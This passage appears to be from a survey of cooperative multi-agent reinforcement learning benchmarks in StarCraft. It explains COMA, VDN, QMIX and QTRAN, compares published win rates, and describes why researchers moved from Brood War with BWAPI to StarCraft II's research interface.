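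The critic's predictions can also be wrong. Researchers who can rewind a system can instead run the alternatives to the end. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Trace Is the State* with a team of two language-model agents. Their ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a learned critic.

### What the critic cannot know

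Foerster and colleagues argued that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, under the usual assumptions for single-agent methods. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the argument holds only if the agents observe the full state. The actors choose actions based on their histories, but the critic's estimate depends on the state, and different histories can lead to the same state.

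For example, a marine that saw an enemy move out of view to the left will follow it, while a marine in the same place that hadn't seen the enemy may walk the wrong way. The state is identical in both situations, so the critic gives them the same value, an average that may fit neither. COMA's critic also receives the agent's current observation, but the state already contains that information. Amato's *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls such critics unsound under partial observability and says their errors can be arbitrarily large, although they can work well when agents see nearly everything.

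### Sight cut to weapon range

The group tested COMA on four battles with equal armies: three marines a side (3m), five marines (5m), five wraiths (5w), and two dragoons with three zealots (2d_3z). The earlier centralised controllers had received the state of the whole map. Foerster and colleagues cut each agent's field of view to the firing range of the ranged units, which made the battles harder in several ways:

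- An agent receives no information about most of the battlefield, including teammates outside its circle.
- The attack-move command disappears, so an agent has to learn to approach a distant enemy with separate move orders.
- A dead enemy and a distant one look the same, because both are missing from the observation. An agent can therefore order an attack on an enemy that is not there, in which case its unit does nothing.

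The observations also leave out hit points. For each unit in view, they list its distance, relative position, type and shield. Marines have no shields, so an agent cannot tell an undamaged enemy marine from one that is about to die. The agents in the replay experiments did receive hit points, so even the same group's two versions of "five marines against five" were different tasks.

StarCraft does not require this restriction. A human player sees whatever any of their units can see, and commands them all. The group narrowed each agent's view to create a decentralised task that would be difficult even with a few units. Samvelyan and colleagues later kept the same principle in SMAC.

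A scripted baseline gives some idea of how much harder the battles became. The script runs forward into range, then focuses fire on one enemy after another. With a local view instead of a full one, its win rate fell from 98 to 66 per cent in 5m, from 74 to 35 per cent in 3m, and only from 68 to 63 per cent in 2d_3z. The researchers removed the attack-move command at the same time as they restricted the view, so we can't tell from these drops how much was due to the missing information alone.

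### COMA against simpler learners

Foerster and colleagues trained every method 35 times on each battle, so the averages are much better evidence of how well a method works than one successful run would be. After every 100 training episodes, they froze the policies and played 200 test battles. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over the final 1,000 test battles, with all agents restricted to the local view.

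| Battle | Script | Independent, V | Independent, Q | Central V | Central Q and V | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 35 | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5m | 66 | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5w | 70 | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2d_3z | 63 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

V stands for a critic that estimates the value of situations, and Q for one that estimates the value of actions. The independent learners' critics receive only the agent's own observations. The critics of the two "central" methods receive the full state, but these methods lack COMA's counterfactual baseline, so all agents receive the same signal at each step. Comparing the columns therefore shows roughly what each part of COMA contributes.

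When the better variant is used in each case, a central critic improves on independent learning by 27 points in 3m, 8 in 5m, 19 in 5w and 12 in 2d_3z. The counterfactual baseline adds a further 4, 10, 6 and 8 points in the same battles. The central critic therefore accounts for most of the total improvement in every battle except 5m.

That result does not fit easily with later theory. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if both kinds of critic use histories and estimate values correctly, centralised and decentralised critics move the policies in the same direction on average, but the centralised critic adds more noise. Its practical advantage would then have to come from having values that are easier to learn. In these experiments, the central critics also received the hit points and cooldown of every allied unit, which the local observations lacked.

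The results look less impressive when compared with those of the simple script. Independent learners lost to it in three of the four battles. COMA beat it easily in 3m and by 15 and 12 percentage points in 5m and 5w. But in 2d_3z, which had the most varied army, the script beat every learner, winning 63 per cent of the time to COMA's 47. The researchers had tuned their settings roughly on 5m and reused them in the other battles, so better settings might have closed some of that gap.

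### Did COMA match the centralised controllers?

Foerster and colleagues describe their best agents as competitive with state-of-the-art centralised controllers. They compare COMA's highest win rates, not its averages, with the 2016 results of Usunier and colleagues, who did not test 3m.

| Battle | COMA, mean | COMA, best | Central Q-learning | Central zero-order search | Script, full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
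| 3m | 87 | 98 | – | – | 74 |
| 5m | 81 | 95 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| 5w | 82 | 98 | 70 | 74 | 82 |
| 2d_3z | 47 | 65 | 61 | 90 | 68 |

The best of 35 runs overstates how well COMA typically performed. If all 35 policies really won 81 per cent of the time, and each played 200 test battles, chance alone would lift the top score to about 87. The remaining gap to 95 suggests that some training runs turned out much better than others. Someone who trained COMA once in 5m should have expected something nearer 81. There is still a case for using the best runs, because the Oxford group took the 2016 scores to be the best results of the centralised methods too.

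Even the best runs support the claim only in part. In 5m, COMA came within five points of the centralised controllers. In 5w it beat them by a wide margin, but COMA had trained on 5w itself, while the controllers, according to a footnote, had trained on a larger wraith battle (fifteen against seventeen) and were only tested on five against five. In 2d_3z, COMA's best run beat centralised Q-learning by four points but fell 25 points short of zero-order search.

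The controllers also played under different rules. Those from 2016 saw the whole map, could use attack-move, and gave orders every nine frames. COMA's agents had only a local view and no attack-move, and they acted every seven frames. The first two differences favour the centralised side, so 95 per cent with a local view may well be a greater achievement than 99 or 100 with a full one. We cannot tell from the scores, because nobody ran the centralised learners and COMA in the same set-up. Such a test would have shown how much a team loses by acting separately.

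A later result makes it unlikely that the local view was the main obstacle in 2d_3z. In *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2019) used observations, actions and rewards similar to COMA's, but no central critic. Each agent stores its most successful past battles and parts of battles. A second network learns to tell these from the agent's ordinary play, and the agent earns extra reward for behaviour that resembles its past successes. Because all teammates receive the same reward, they tend to store the same battles and so imitate the same joint plan.

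These agents won 87 per cent of battles in 2d_3z and 96 per cent in 5m, averaged over five runs, compared with COMA's published 47 and 81. Hao and colleagues copied COMA's figures from the 2017 paper instead of rerunning the method. Their own plain independent learner won 45 per cent in 5m, while the two in the Oxford experiments had won 58 and 63, so the set-ups or the quality of the baselines probably differed. That difference is too small to explain a 40-point lead in 2d_3z. Agents with a narrow view could win that battle most of the time, which COMA's agents had not learned to do.

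## Why researchers moved from Brood War to StarCraft II

The Oxford group moved its battles to StarCraft II in *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018), which tested a new learning method in the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE). DeepMind and Blizzard had released SC2LE the year before. The group preferred it to Brood War because it was "actively supported by the game developers" and offered "a more stable testing environment". They said it also eased many of the older platform's practical difficulties, including complicated programming interfaces and external emulation software.

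Both difficulties arose because Brood War had no official interface for research. Outside programmers had to attach one to a finished Windows game without access to its source code.

### Attaching a program to a closed game

To use BWAPI, a researcher installs Brood War, updates it to version 1.16.1 and starts it through a separate launcher. The launcher inserts BWAPI's code into the running game, so the two share memory. As Churchill explains in lecture slides, BWAPI then calls the bot's functions on events such as the start of a game, a new frame or the death of a unit.

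Brood War has no command that reports a marine's hit points to another program. BWAPI instead reads them directly from the game's memory, and its developers had to find where the game stores such data by studying the compiled program. According to the technical overview of BWAPI, version 1.16.1 of the game always loads at the same memory address, so the developers could write the locations into their code as fixed numbers. By default, BWAPI gives a bot only the information a human player could see.

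The fixed numbers tie BWAPI to one version of the game. If a patch moves the data, BWAPI reads the wrong part of memory, and someone has to find the locations again. Blizzard started patching Brood War again in 2017, eight years after version 1.16.1, but bot programmers stayed with 1.16.1. CILab, a South Korean laboratory that ran a bot competition, still required it in 2018.

Using BWAPI also posed a legal problem. Its developers describe it on the project's home page as a third-party "hack" that violates the game's licence agreement.

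### Passing the battle to a neural network

BWAPI's developers designed it for bots written in C++, while deep learning researchers work in software made for neural networks. Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues (2016), in *TorchCraft*, called machine learning research on such games "currently tedious" and released a library that links Brood War to Torch, a machine learning framework. TorchCraft uses BWAPI and inserts further code into the game, which acts as a server. The learner connects to this server, and the two programs repeat four steps:

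1. The server sends the state of the battle to the learner.
2. The learner's network chooses orders for the units.
3. The learner sends the orders back to the server.
4. The game carries them out and computes what happens next.

The programs take strict turns, so the game waits as long as the network needs. The state arrives as a table with one entry per unit, which lists the unit's number, position, hit points, shields, current target, weapon damage, weapon range and the number of frames until it can fire again. Enemy units have entries in the same format. A learner therefore receives everything it needs for focus fire or kiting as numbers and doesn't have to extract it from a picture.

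TorchCraft can connect to StarCraft in two ways, each with a drawback. The learner can connect as an ordinary bot, which makes it easy to run many copies at once, but the connection closes after every match and the learner has to reconnect. TorchCraft can also attach to the game from outside and keep the connection open. In 2016, this second method allowed only one learner per copy of the operating system, so running ten at once required ten virtual machines.

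An order to a single marine passed from the learner through TorchCraft and BWAPI into the game. Different people maintained each layer, and a fault could arise in any of them.

### Windows software on Linux servers

Learning takes so many battles that researchers usually run it on clusters of servers, most of which use Linux. In *StarCraft II*, the paper that introduced SC2LE, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) ran 100 experiments for each method. Each experiment lasted 600 million decisions, with eight game steps per decision. That makes 4.8 billion game steps, or nearly seven years of continuous play at the 22.4 steps per second of a fast human game.

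BWAPI works only with the Windows version of Brood War. On a Linux server, a researcher can run the game in a Windows virtual machine or under Wine, which translates a Windows program's requests into Linux ones. Rashid and colleagues presumably meant such software when they complained about emulation. This software also introduced faults, and BWAPI contains a workaround for one that occurs under Wine.

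By April 2017, volunteers had also built OpenBW, an open-source rewrite of the Brood War engine that could run bots directly on Linux through a modified BWAPI. According to *OpenBW introduction*, such a copy is hard to make because it must reproduce version 1.16.1 exactly, and even a tiny error soon leads to a completely different game. The modified interface, *BWAPI for OpenBW*, no longer works with the original Brood War, and its developers warn that they may make incompatible changes at any time.

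Researchers could therefore avoid emulation before SC2LE appeared, but only by relying on an unfinished copy of the game.

### An interface from the game's developer

*DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds, 2017) announced SC2LE on 9 August 2017. Blizzard had built an interface into StarCraft II, and DeepMind had written PySC2, a Python library that makes the interface easier to use for reinforcement learning. The ordinary Windows and Mac versions accept commands through this interface. Blizzard also produced a separate Linux build without a graphical display. Blizzard's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* describes this build as a standalone package for research in the cloud.

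The learner and the game exchange messages in a format that Blizzard has published. The learner first requests a new game on a particular map and joins it. It then repeatedly requests an observation, sends orders for its units, and asks the game to advance by a chosen number of steps. The game stays paused until it receives that last request. A researcher can also run the game in real time, for example to play against the learner.

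BWAPI could already do much of this, but only by interfering with the game's internal workings. The table compares how a program carries out four basic tasks on each platform.

| Task | Brood War with BWAPI | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a map | Hide every other map in the folder from the game | Name the map when requesting a new game |
| Act at a given frame | Intercept the function that checks whether the game is paused, which runs once per frame | Request a number of steps, then send orders |
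| Order one unit | Change the player's selection, give the order, then restore the selection | Send the order with the unit's number |
| Repeat the same random events | Intercept the game's request for the system time | Set the random seed |

Each BWAPI method depends on the internals of Brood War version 1.16.1. Blizzard can change StarCraft II's internals without changing the requests its API accepts.

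StarCraft II did not necessarily run faster than Brood War. Vinyals and colleagues reported that a single copy of StarCraft II ran at 200 to 700 steps per second on a full-size map, which is 9 to 31 times the speed of a fast human game. On a small map, it reached 1,600 to 2,000 steps per second, or 71 to 89 times that speed. In 2012, Churchill and colleagues reported that Brood War with BWAPI could run at up to 32 times normal speed. These figures come from different machines and tasks, so they don't show which platform trains a team sooner.

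### Seeds, replays and permission

StarCraft II is almost deterministic, but it has two main sources of randomness. The delay between a unit's shots can be up to one step shorter or two steps longer than usual, which stops a line of marines from firing in perfect unison. The order in which the game updates its units also varies. This randomness can decide a close fight, though Vinyals and colleagues describe it as mainly cosmetic. A marine needs eight hits to kill another marine. If two marines start firing at each other at the same moment, one will often gain a step or more over the seven delays between those shots and survive.

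A random seed is a number that fixes all of these chance events in advance. With the same seed, orders and game version, a battle plays out identically every time, which makes bugs in a program much easier to find. To measure a win rate, researchers need many seeds, because a single seed tests a policy on only one sequence of chance events.

StarCraft II's replays rely on the same property. A replay file stores the seed and every player's orders, and the game recomputes the rest. A researcher needs the exact game version that produced a replay to play it back correctly. In their announcement, Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds promised that a first set of 65,000 human games would grow to more than half a million within weeks. These were full games, so they were more useful for learning to play the whole game than for training a team of five marines.

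Blizzard also gave researchers explicit permission to use StarCraft II. Its project page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, provides the Linux builds, maps and replays in password-protected files. Users accept Blizzard's AI and Machine Learning License by typing the password, "iagreetotheeula". A university or company could now run thousands of copies without violating Blizzard's terms, although Rashid and colleagues did not list this among their reasons for choosing the game.

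### A screen or a list of units

SC2LE offers a program two very different ways to play. DeepMind's agents used feature layers, which are simplified images of the game. Each layer is a grid, for example of 64 by 64 cells, that shows one kind of information, such as unit type, hit points or owner. One set of layers shows the camera's view in detail, and another shows the whole map coarsely. The agent acts much as a person does with a mouse, selecting units by clicking on them or drawing a box around them, then clicking on a target. Vinyals and colleagues count roughly 10⁸ possible actions.

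They chose this design partly because it makes human games easier to imitate and keeps a program from winning through superhuman speed. The design also makes fine control of single units slow. If five marines each need a different target, the agent has to select and order them one at a time. At one action every eight steps, the ten actions take 80 steps, or five seconds at the game's normal speed. A marine with a cooldown of 0.86 seconds can fire six shots in that time.

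The raw interface lets a program play without controlling a camera or mouse. The program receives a list of all visible units with their type, owner, position and health, and gives orders by unit number, such as telling unit 3 to attack unit 7. Five marines can receive five different orders at the same step, which makes the interface the natural choice for research with one agent per marine. Vinyals and colleagues compare it to BWAPI but did not use it to train their agents, since it would count as cheating in a contest with humans.

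Blizzard's raw interface standardised the connection to the game, but each research group still had to decide what a single marine could observe and do. The interface lists everything that any of the player's units can see, so a program that passes the whole list to every marine gives them all a shared view. To make the battle decentralised, Rashid and colleagues had to limit each agent to its own sight range, as the Oxford group had done in Brood War.

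DeepMind was mainly interested in the full game, in which its first agents never beat the easiest built-in AI. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019, but it is a centralised controller, so it does not test cooperation between separate agents.

### Ready-made battles

SC2LE came with seven mini-games, each a small map that isolates part of the full game. Two are pure combat. In DefeatRoaches, nine marines fight four roaches, which are armoured Zerg units. Whenever the player kills all four, five more marines and four new roaches appear, until time runs out. The player gains 10 points for each dead roach and loses 1 for each dead marine. DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings works the same way, but the enemies are zerglings and exploding banelings, worth 5 points each.

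Unlike a win rate, this scoring reflects how many marines survive each round. Survivors fight in the next round, so a player who wins with four marines left will usually end with a higher score than one who wins with two. The table gives the mean scores that Vinyals and colleagues report. "Random search" means the best of many untrained networks.

| Player | DefeatRoaches | DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings |
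|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 | 23 |
| Random search | 51 | 55 |
| Best trained agent | 101 | 96 |
| DeepMind game tester | 41 | 729 |
| Grandmaster player | 215 | 727 |

The tester, a novice, did worse than random search against the roaches but slightly better than the Grandmaster against the banelings. How a learner compared with "human level" therefore depended heavily on the battle and on which human was used for comparison. The best trained agents reached about half of the Grandmaster's score in one game and an eighth in the other.

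The mini-games also offered a good way to share tasks, because a map file can define the reward, the time limit and the permitted actions. Anyone who loads the file gets the same task. Vinyals and colleagues urged other researchers to create new tasks this way instead of changing the rules in their own code, so that scores would be directly comparable. This would have prevented some of the confusion in Brood War research, where battles with the same name had different set-ups.

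The mini-games did not suit research on teamwork, however, because one player controls all the marines and sees everything they see. Researchers who wanted separate agents still had to build their own battles and put some of the rules in their own code.

### What "stable" can mean

Rashid and colleagues did not explain in what sense SC2LE was more stable. They may have meant that the software crashes less often, that its interface changes less, or that the rules of the game stay the same. These properties are largely independent, and some matter more than others for comparing results.

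Crashes mainly waste time. They distort a comparison only if researchers count crashed battles differently. Suppose a team wins 152 of 200 test battles, loses 38 and fails to finish 10 because of crashes. Its win rate is 80 per cent if the researchers leave out the crashed battles and 76 per cent if they count them as defeats. This four-point difference is as large as the gain from COMA's counterfactual baseline in the three-marine battle. Researchers can avoid the problem by setting a clear rule for crashed battles.

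Brood War bots had known stability problems. A bot that runs inside the game's process can crash the whole game. BWAPI can also connect to a bot in a separate process, but its developers describe that mode as poorly maintained and prone to memory errors in very long games. TorchCraft allows many short battles within one long game, so these errors may have affected micromanagement research too. Blizzard's engineers can fix faults in StarCraft II itself, which BWAPI's volunteers could not do for Brood War. StarCraft II may therefore crash less often, but Rashid and colleagues give no crash rate for either platform.

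Interface changes are usually easy to notice because programs that rely on the old version stop working. Researchers can then repair the programs or keep using the old interface. CILab's 2019 competition kept old interfaces in use by supporting BWAPI versions 3.7.4, 4.1.2, 4.2.0 and 4.4.0. The interface had kept changing while the game stayed the same. For StarCraft II, Blizzard supplies a file that links the interface's action numbers to the game's internal ones, so a program can keep using the same number for an attack even if a patch changes the internal one.

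Changes to the rules are the most serious threat to comparison because every program still runs and produces a win rate, with no visible sign that the battle has changed. If a patch raised the marine's damage from 6 to 7, an enemy marine with 45 hit points would die on the seventh hit instead of the eighth. Blizzard could also change the battle by adjusting how the built-in AI picks its targets. In a Dec-POMDP, both changes alter the transition function T, so researchers who test one learning method before such a patch and another after it are comparing solutions to different problems.

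Blizzard's frequent updates to StarCraft II helped players but made the game less stable as a benchmark. It was a competitive game with millions of players, and Blizzard updated it about once a month, often with small adjustments to keep the three races balanced.

Blizzard has kept old versions of the game available, and its project page lists 18 Linux builds, from version 3.16.1 to 4.10. Two laboratories can play under identical rules by choosing the same build, and readers can check this if the laboratories report it. But SMAC's installation guide allows any version from 3.16.1 onwards, and on Windows or a Mac the software looks for the latest one installed. In November 2019, a user on Blizzard's project page noted that the Windows game had moved to version 4.11.0, which is newer than any of the listed Linux builds. Two researchers could therefore follow the same instructions and end up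 with different versions of the game, and later work found that scores differ between versions.

Official support can also end. Ecosyste.ms' *s2client-api* lists no changes to Blizzard's C++ library for the StarCraft II interface between December 2019 and April 2025. Facebook researchers had started TorchCraft as an open-source project, so its upkeep did not depend on Blizzard, and GitHub lists an update to it as late as August 2021.

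### The case for staying with Brood War

Brood War's great advantage was that its rules no longer changed. BWAPI worked only with version 1.16.1, which made the interface awkward but meant that everyone who used it played the same version by default and was unaffected by new patches.

Researchers using Brood War could also draw on a decade of software. Programmers had written bots for yearly competitions since 2010, and open-source combat simulators let researchers test tactics outside the game. But most of this work was for the full game. The competition organisers had dropped their combat-only tournaments after the first year, so there were few ready-made opponents for battles between small groups.

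The earlier results were another reason to stay with Brood War, but they were already hard to compare, so researchers lost less by moving to StarCraft II than the number of published results suggests. By 2018, researchers had published win rates for central controllers, scripts and separate agents in battles such as five marines against five. A group that stayed with Brood War could, in principle, compare a new method with all of them. However, even the built-in AI's win rate in the same-named battle had differed widely between papers. Although the game itself no longer changed, results are hard to compare if researchers set up the battle differently or give the agents different information.

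Rashid and colleagues argued for the move on practical grounds. Their reasons are credible because several of them had worked on the 2017 Brood War experiments. But they did not run the same method in both games, and they reported no figures for set-up time, speed or reliability, so their account does not show how much the new platform improved on the old one.

The names 3m and 5m stayed the same in StarCraft II, but the battles changed. A marine survives one more hit in StarCraft II than in Brood War, and a different script controls the enemy. Researchers therefore could not use COMA's average of 87 per cent in the Brood War version of 3m to judge what a good score would be in the new one.

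## The first StarCraft II battle tasks and QMIX, 2018

Rashid and colleagues introduced QMIX along with their StarCraft II battles. The method combines one value estimate per agent into an estimate of the team's value, an approach called value factorisation. Each agent chooses its actions directly from its own estimate, whereas COMA's critic only guided separate policies.

### Adding up the agents' values

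The simplest way to combine the estimates is to add them. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, proposed this method, known as VDN:

Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here **h** is the list of all the agents' histories. After each step, the algorithm computes a single error for the team,

error = r + γ max Q_tot(**h**′, ·) − Q_tot(**h**, **a**)

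and uses it to adjust every agent's network.

Adding the agents' value estimates together, as VDN does, helps with credit assignment. Suppose one marine makes a kill worth 10 points to the team while its teammate walks away, and ignore later rewards. The shooter already estimates its shot at 10, and the teammate estimates walking away at 0. In independent Q-learning (IQL), the teammate would wrongly raise its estimate for walking away. In VDN, the two estimates add up to 10, so the error is zero and neither estimate changes. This benefit depends on the shooter's estimate being right. Early in training, when both estimates are near zero, both marines still get credit for the kill.

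A sum is largest when each term is largest, so if every agent picks the action it values most, the team takes the same joint action that a central controller would choose by maximising the total.

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN in small two-player mazes, running each method ten times per task. VDN clearly beat both independent learners and a centralised controller. The controller often learned to use only one player, because the other's clumsy early attempts lowered the team's reward. The researchers call this the "lazy agent" problem. VDN could also have this problem in one hard task, unless the players shared network weights.

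In a task called Fetch, the players carry items back to a base, and the team scores 5 points for each delivery. The reward does not show which player made the delivery, but in one game that the researchers plotted, a player's own estimate rose sharply just before it delivered an item.

### Why each agent can choose for itself

If the team's value is the sum of the agents' values, changing one agent's action changes the total by the same amount whatever its teammates do. That is often wrong in a battle. If it takes two more hits to kill an enemy, a marine's shot is worth much more when a teammate fires at the same enemy.

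QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function, subject to one condition:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

When one agent's value rises and the others stay the same, the team's value may rise or stay level, but it never falls. Such a function is called monotonic. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is enough for the agents to choose separately. With five marines, the argument runs as follows:

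1. Start with any joint action.
2. Switch the first marine to the action it values most. Its own value rises or stays the same, so the team's value cannot fall.
3. Do the same for the other four marines, one at a time.

Every marine now takes the action with its highest individual value, and the team's value is at least as high as at the start. This holds for any starting joint action, so no joint action has a higher team value than this one.

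Training needs the same result, because the error formula contains the maximum of Q_tot over all joint actions. With five marines and 12 actions per marine, the algorithm can find that maximum by checking five lists of 12 values instead of 248,832 combinations.

### How the state sets the weights

QMIX combines the agents' values in a small neural network, the mixing network. If **q** is the list of the agents' values for their chosen actions, then

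Q_tot = w₂(s) · ELU(W₁(s) **q** + b₁(s)) + b₂(s)

ELU is a fixed, increasing function, and the weights W₁ and w₂ contain no negative numbers, so raising any agent's value can never lower the result. The biases b₁ and b₂ may be negative because they only shift the result.

The weights and biases depend on s, the full state of the battle. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, take the state as input and output the weights, which are made non-negative by taking their absolute values. The same estimate from a marine can therefore count for more at one moment than at another.

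Feeding the state straight into the mixing network would not work as well, because that network's weights must be non-negative, a restriction the hypernetworks don't have. The team's value could then never fall as the enemies' hit points rose, for example.

After training, the researchers can discard the mixing network and the hypernetworks and keep only a recurrent network. This network takes an agent's current observation and last action and outputs a value for each possible action. All agents use copies of the same network, and each adds its identity number to the input.

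### Seven or eight points

Rashid and colleagues compared VDN and QMIX in a two-step game for two agents. In the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two payoff tables the agents will face next, and agent 2's action has no effect. In one table, every pair of actions pays 7. The other pays:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

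The best plan is to choose this table and have both agents play B, which earns 8 points. Both methods were trained on random actions, so their training data covered every option many times.

When agent 2 switches from A to B, the team gains 1 point if agent 1 plays A and 7 if agent 1 plays B. A sum has to assign the same gain in both cases. If all four pairs of actions occur equally often, the closest sum has values of −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, and VDN learned −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51. VDN correctly ranks the pair of Bs highest but values it at about 6.5 instead of 8, so agent 1 prefers the table that always gives 7 points.

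QMIX learned the values 0, 1, 1 and 8, and the agents earned 8 points. It's easy to write down a monotonic function that does this. Let each agent value A at 0 and B at 1, and let x be the sum of their two values. Then

Q_tot = x + 6 max(0, x − 1)

gives 0 when both play A, 1 when only one plays B, and 8 when both do. All the weights are positive.

IQL also received only 7. Its agents estimated the value of B in the risky table at about 4.5, the average of 1 and 8, because each agent's partner had acted at random during training.

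### When the best action depends on a teammate

A QMIX agent ranks its actions in a single order for each history, so that ranking cannot always be right if the agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

The example of two marines facing two enemies that each need two more hits is such a case. Suppose the team earns 10 points if both marines shoot the same enemy and nothing if they split their fire. If all four combinations occur equally often in training, the best monotonic fit in which the marines prefer different enemies has the same error as the best one in which they prefer the same enemy, so the fit alone gives them no reason to coordinate. The limitation applies only to simultaneous choices. If a marine can observe what its teammate has already done, that observation becomes part of its history and can change how it ranks its actions.

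Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, constructed a harsher game, in which QMIX fails outright:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents should play A, but they are penalized if only one does. After training on random actions, QMIX valued all five action pairs that include A at about −8, the average of their rewards. Its agents avoided A and got a reward of 0, as did VDN's. Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, got the reward of 8. But when Rashid and colleagues later tested QTRAN in StarCraft II battles, it did worse than QMIX.

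The failure also depends on how the agents explore. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed QMIX's requirement that weights be non-negative and let the agents mostly take their preferred actions during training. This version found the best pair of actions in a similar game. The researchers prove that, in games with a single decision, this kind of training moves away from solutions where the agents' separate choices miss the best joint action. Their version also beat QMIX in three hard StarCraft II battles, but for those battles they had also changed the learning target and added a reward for exploring, so removing the constraint may not explain the whole gain.

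Limited sight can also keep an agent from distinguishing two situations that call for different actions. The agent may then rank its actions wrongly, and the mixing network cannot correct the order.

Researchers still build on QMIX. *SACHI* (2026) uses it to combine the values of agents that share information through a graph network. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how QMIX and similar methods get stuck on inferior joint actions.

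### Six battles between equal armies

Rashid and colleagues set up six battles in StarCraft II, each between two identical armies. Stalkers are ranged Protoss walkers, and the colossus is a much larger Protoss war machine. The table also gives a scripted baseline's win rate as a percentage.

| Battle | Units on each side | Time limit (steps) | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 marines | 60 | 76 |
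| 5m | 5 marines | 60 | 60 |
| 8m | 8 marines | 120 | 95 |
| 2s_3z | 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 120 | 82 |
| 3s_5z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 150 | 45 |
| 1c_3s_5z | 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 200 | 70 |

The built-in AI controlled the enemy at "medium" difficulty, with orders to attack from the start. The units' starting positions varied from battle to battle. A battle that reached the time limit counted as a loss.

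Each agent could see 9 units away but shoot only 6, so it had to walk towards a distant enemy before firing. By default, the game makes an idle unit fire at enemies in range or return fire when attacked. The researchers switched off these automatic responses, so a marine did nothing without an order.

An agent's observation listed the distance and relative position of each visible unit and, in the mixed armies, its type. As in COMA's battles, it did not include hit points. The full state, which QMIX's hypernetworks received during training, included hit points, shields and cooldowns. VDN and IQL did not receive this information, which gave QMIX an advantage beyond its more flexible mixing.

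The team earned points for damage dealt, plus 10 per kill and 200 for winning, scaled so that the maximum for a battle was 20. In 5m, the unscaled maximum is 225 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for the win, or 475 in total. A team that killed four marines and then lost would still earn at least 220 points, or 46 per cent. Unlike COMA's reward, this one did not penalise damage taken, so the agents had little reason to keep their marines alive once they were sure to win.

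### QMIX against VDN and independent learning

The researchers trained each method 20 times per battle. Every 100 episodes they paused training and had the agents play 20 test battles without random exploration, so each point on the published curves averages 400 battles. At a win rate near 50 per cent, chance in the battles would move that average by up to about five points either way, and differences between training runs add to that.

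QMIX did best overall, VDN came second and IQL last. IQL did not learn to win consistently in any of the six battles. VDN won most of its battles in 5m and 8m but was unreliable in 3m. It matched QMIX in 8m, but that result is not very informative because the script already won 95 per cent there. The gap between QMIX and VDN was largest in 3s_5z and 1c_3s_5z, where VDN won less often than the script.

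VDN and IQL both improved early in training by learning to attack the first enemy they saw, which works fairly well. Their win rates then fell as they began to move around more while exploring. VDN recovered by learning to combine small movements with firing, but IQL did not.

The study did not include COMA, so it ranked only methods based on Q-learning. Later tuning changed how QMIX compared with simpler methods.

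### Which part of QMIX helped?

To find out why QMIX did better, the researchers tested three reduced versions:

- QMIX-NS has mixing weights that do not depend on the state.
- QMIX-Lin has no hidden layer in the mixing network, so it computes a weighted sum whose weights depend on the state.
- VDN-S adds a single term that depends on the state to VDN's plain sum.

In 3m, non-linear mixing made little difference. In 2s_3z and 3s_5z, only full QMIX did well, and QMIX-NS was no better or only slightly better than VDN. The group concluded in 2018 that controlling armies with several unit types requires both the state and non-linear mixing.

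By 2020, Rashid and colleagues had revised the second half of that conclusion. They plotted the functions that the mixing network had learned in newer StarCraft II battles and found them almost linear for most of each battle. They also tested a mixing network with two layers but no nonlinear function between them. Like QMIX-Lin, this network can only compute a weighted sum, but it recovered most of QMIX's advantage. The extra layer apparently helps mainly by making training faster. In the newer battle with three stalkers and five zealots a side, QMIX-Lin matched QMIX, though it had done worse than QMIX with the same armies in 2018.

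The two-step game does not explain QMIX's success in StarCraft. QMIX-Lin earns only 7 in that game because no weighted sum can represent the payoffs, but a weighted sum was nearly always enough in the battles, provided that its weights could change with the state.

### Semicircles and shields

Rashid and colleagues also observed that in 8m, teams trained with either QMIX or VDN learned to spread their marines into a semicircle before the enemy arrived, so they could fire from the sides as well as the front.

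The methods differed more in 2s_3z. Zealots are especially effective against stalkers, so a good player keeps enemy zealots away from their own stalkers. QMIX's zealots blocked the enemy zealots and fought them while the stalkers fired from a safe distance, and the whole team then attacked the enemy stalkers. VDN's units ran to the left and attacked whatever came into range, without regard to position or unit type. VDN-S did not learn to protect its stalkers either.

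This is more direct evidence of teamwork than a win rate, since the zealots' blocking helps only if the stalkers use the time to shoot. But the researchers do not report how many of the 20 trained teams behaved this way.

### The same names in another game

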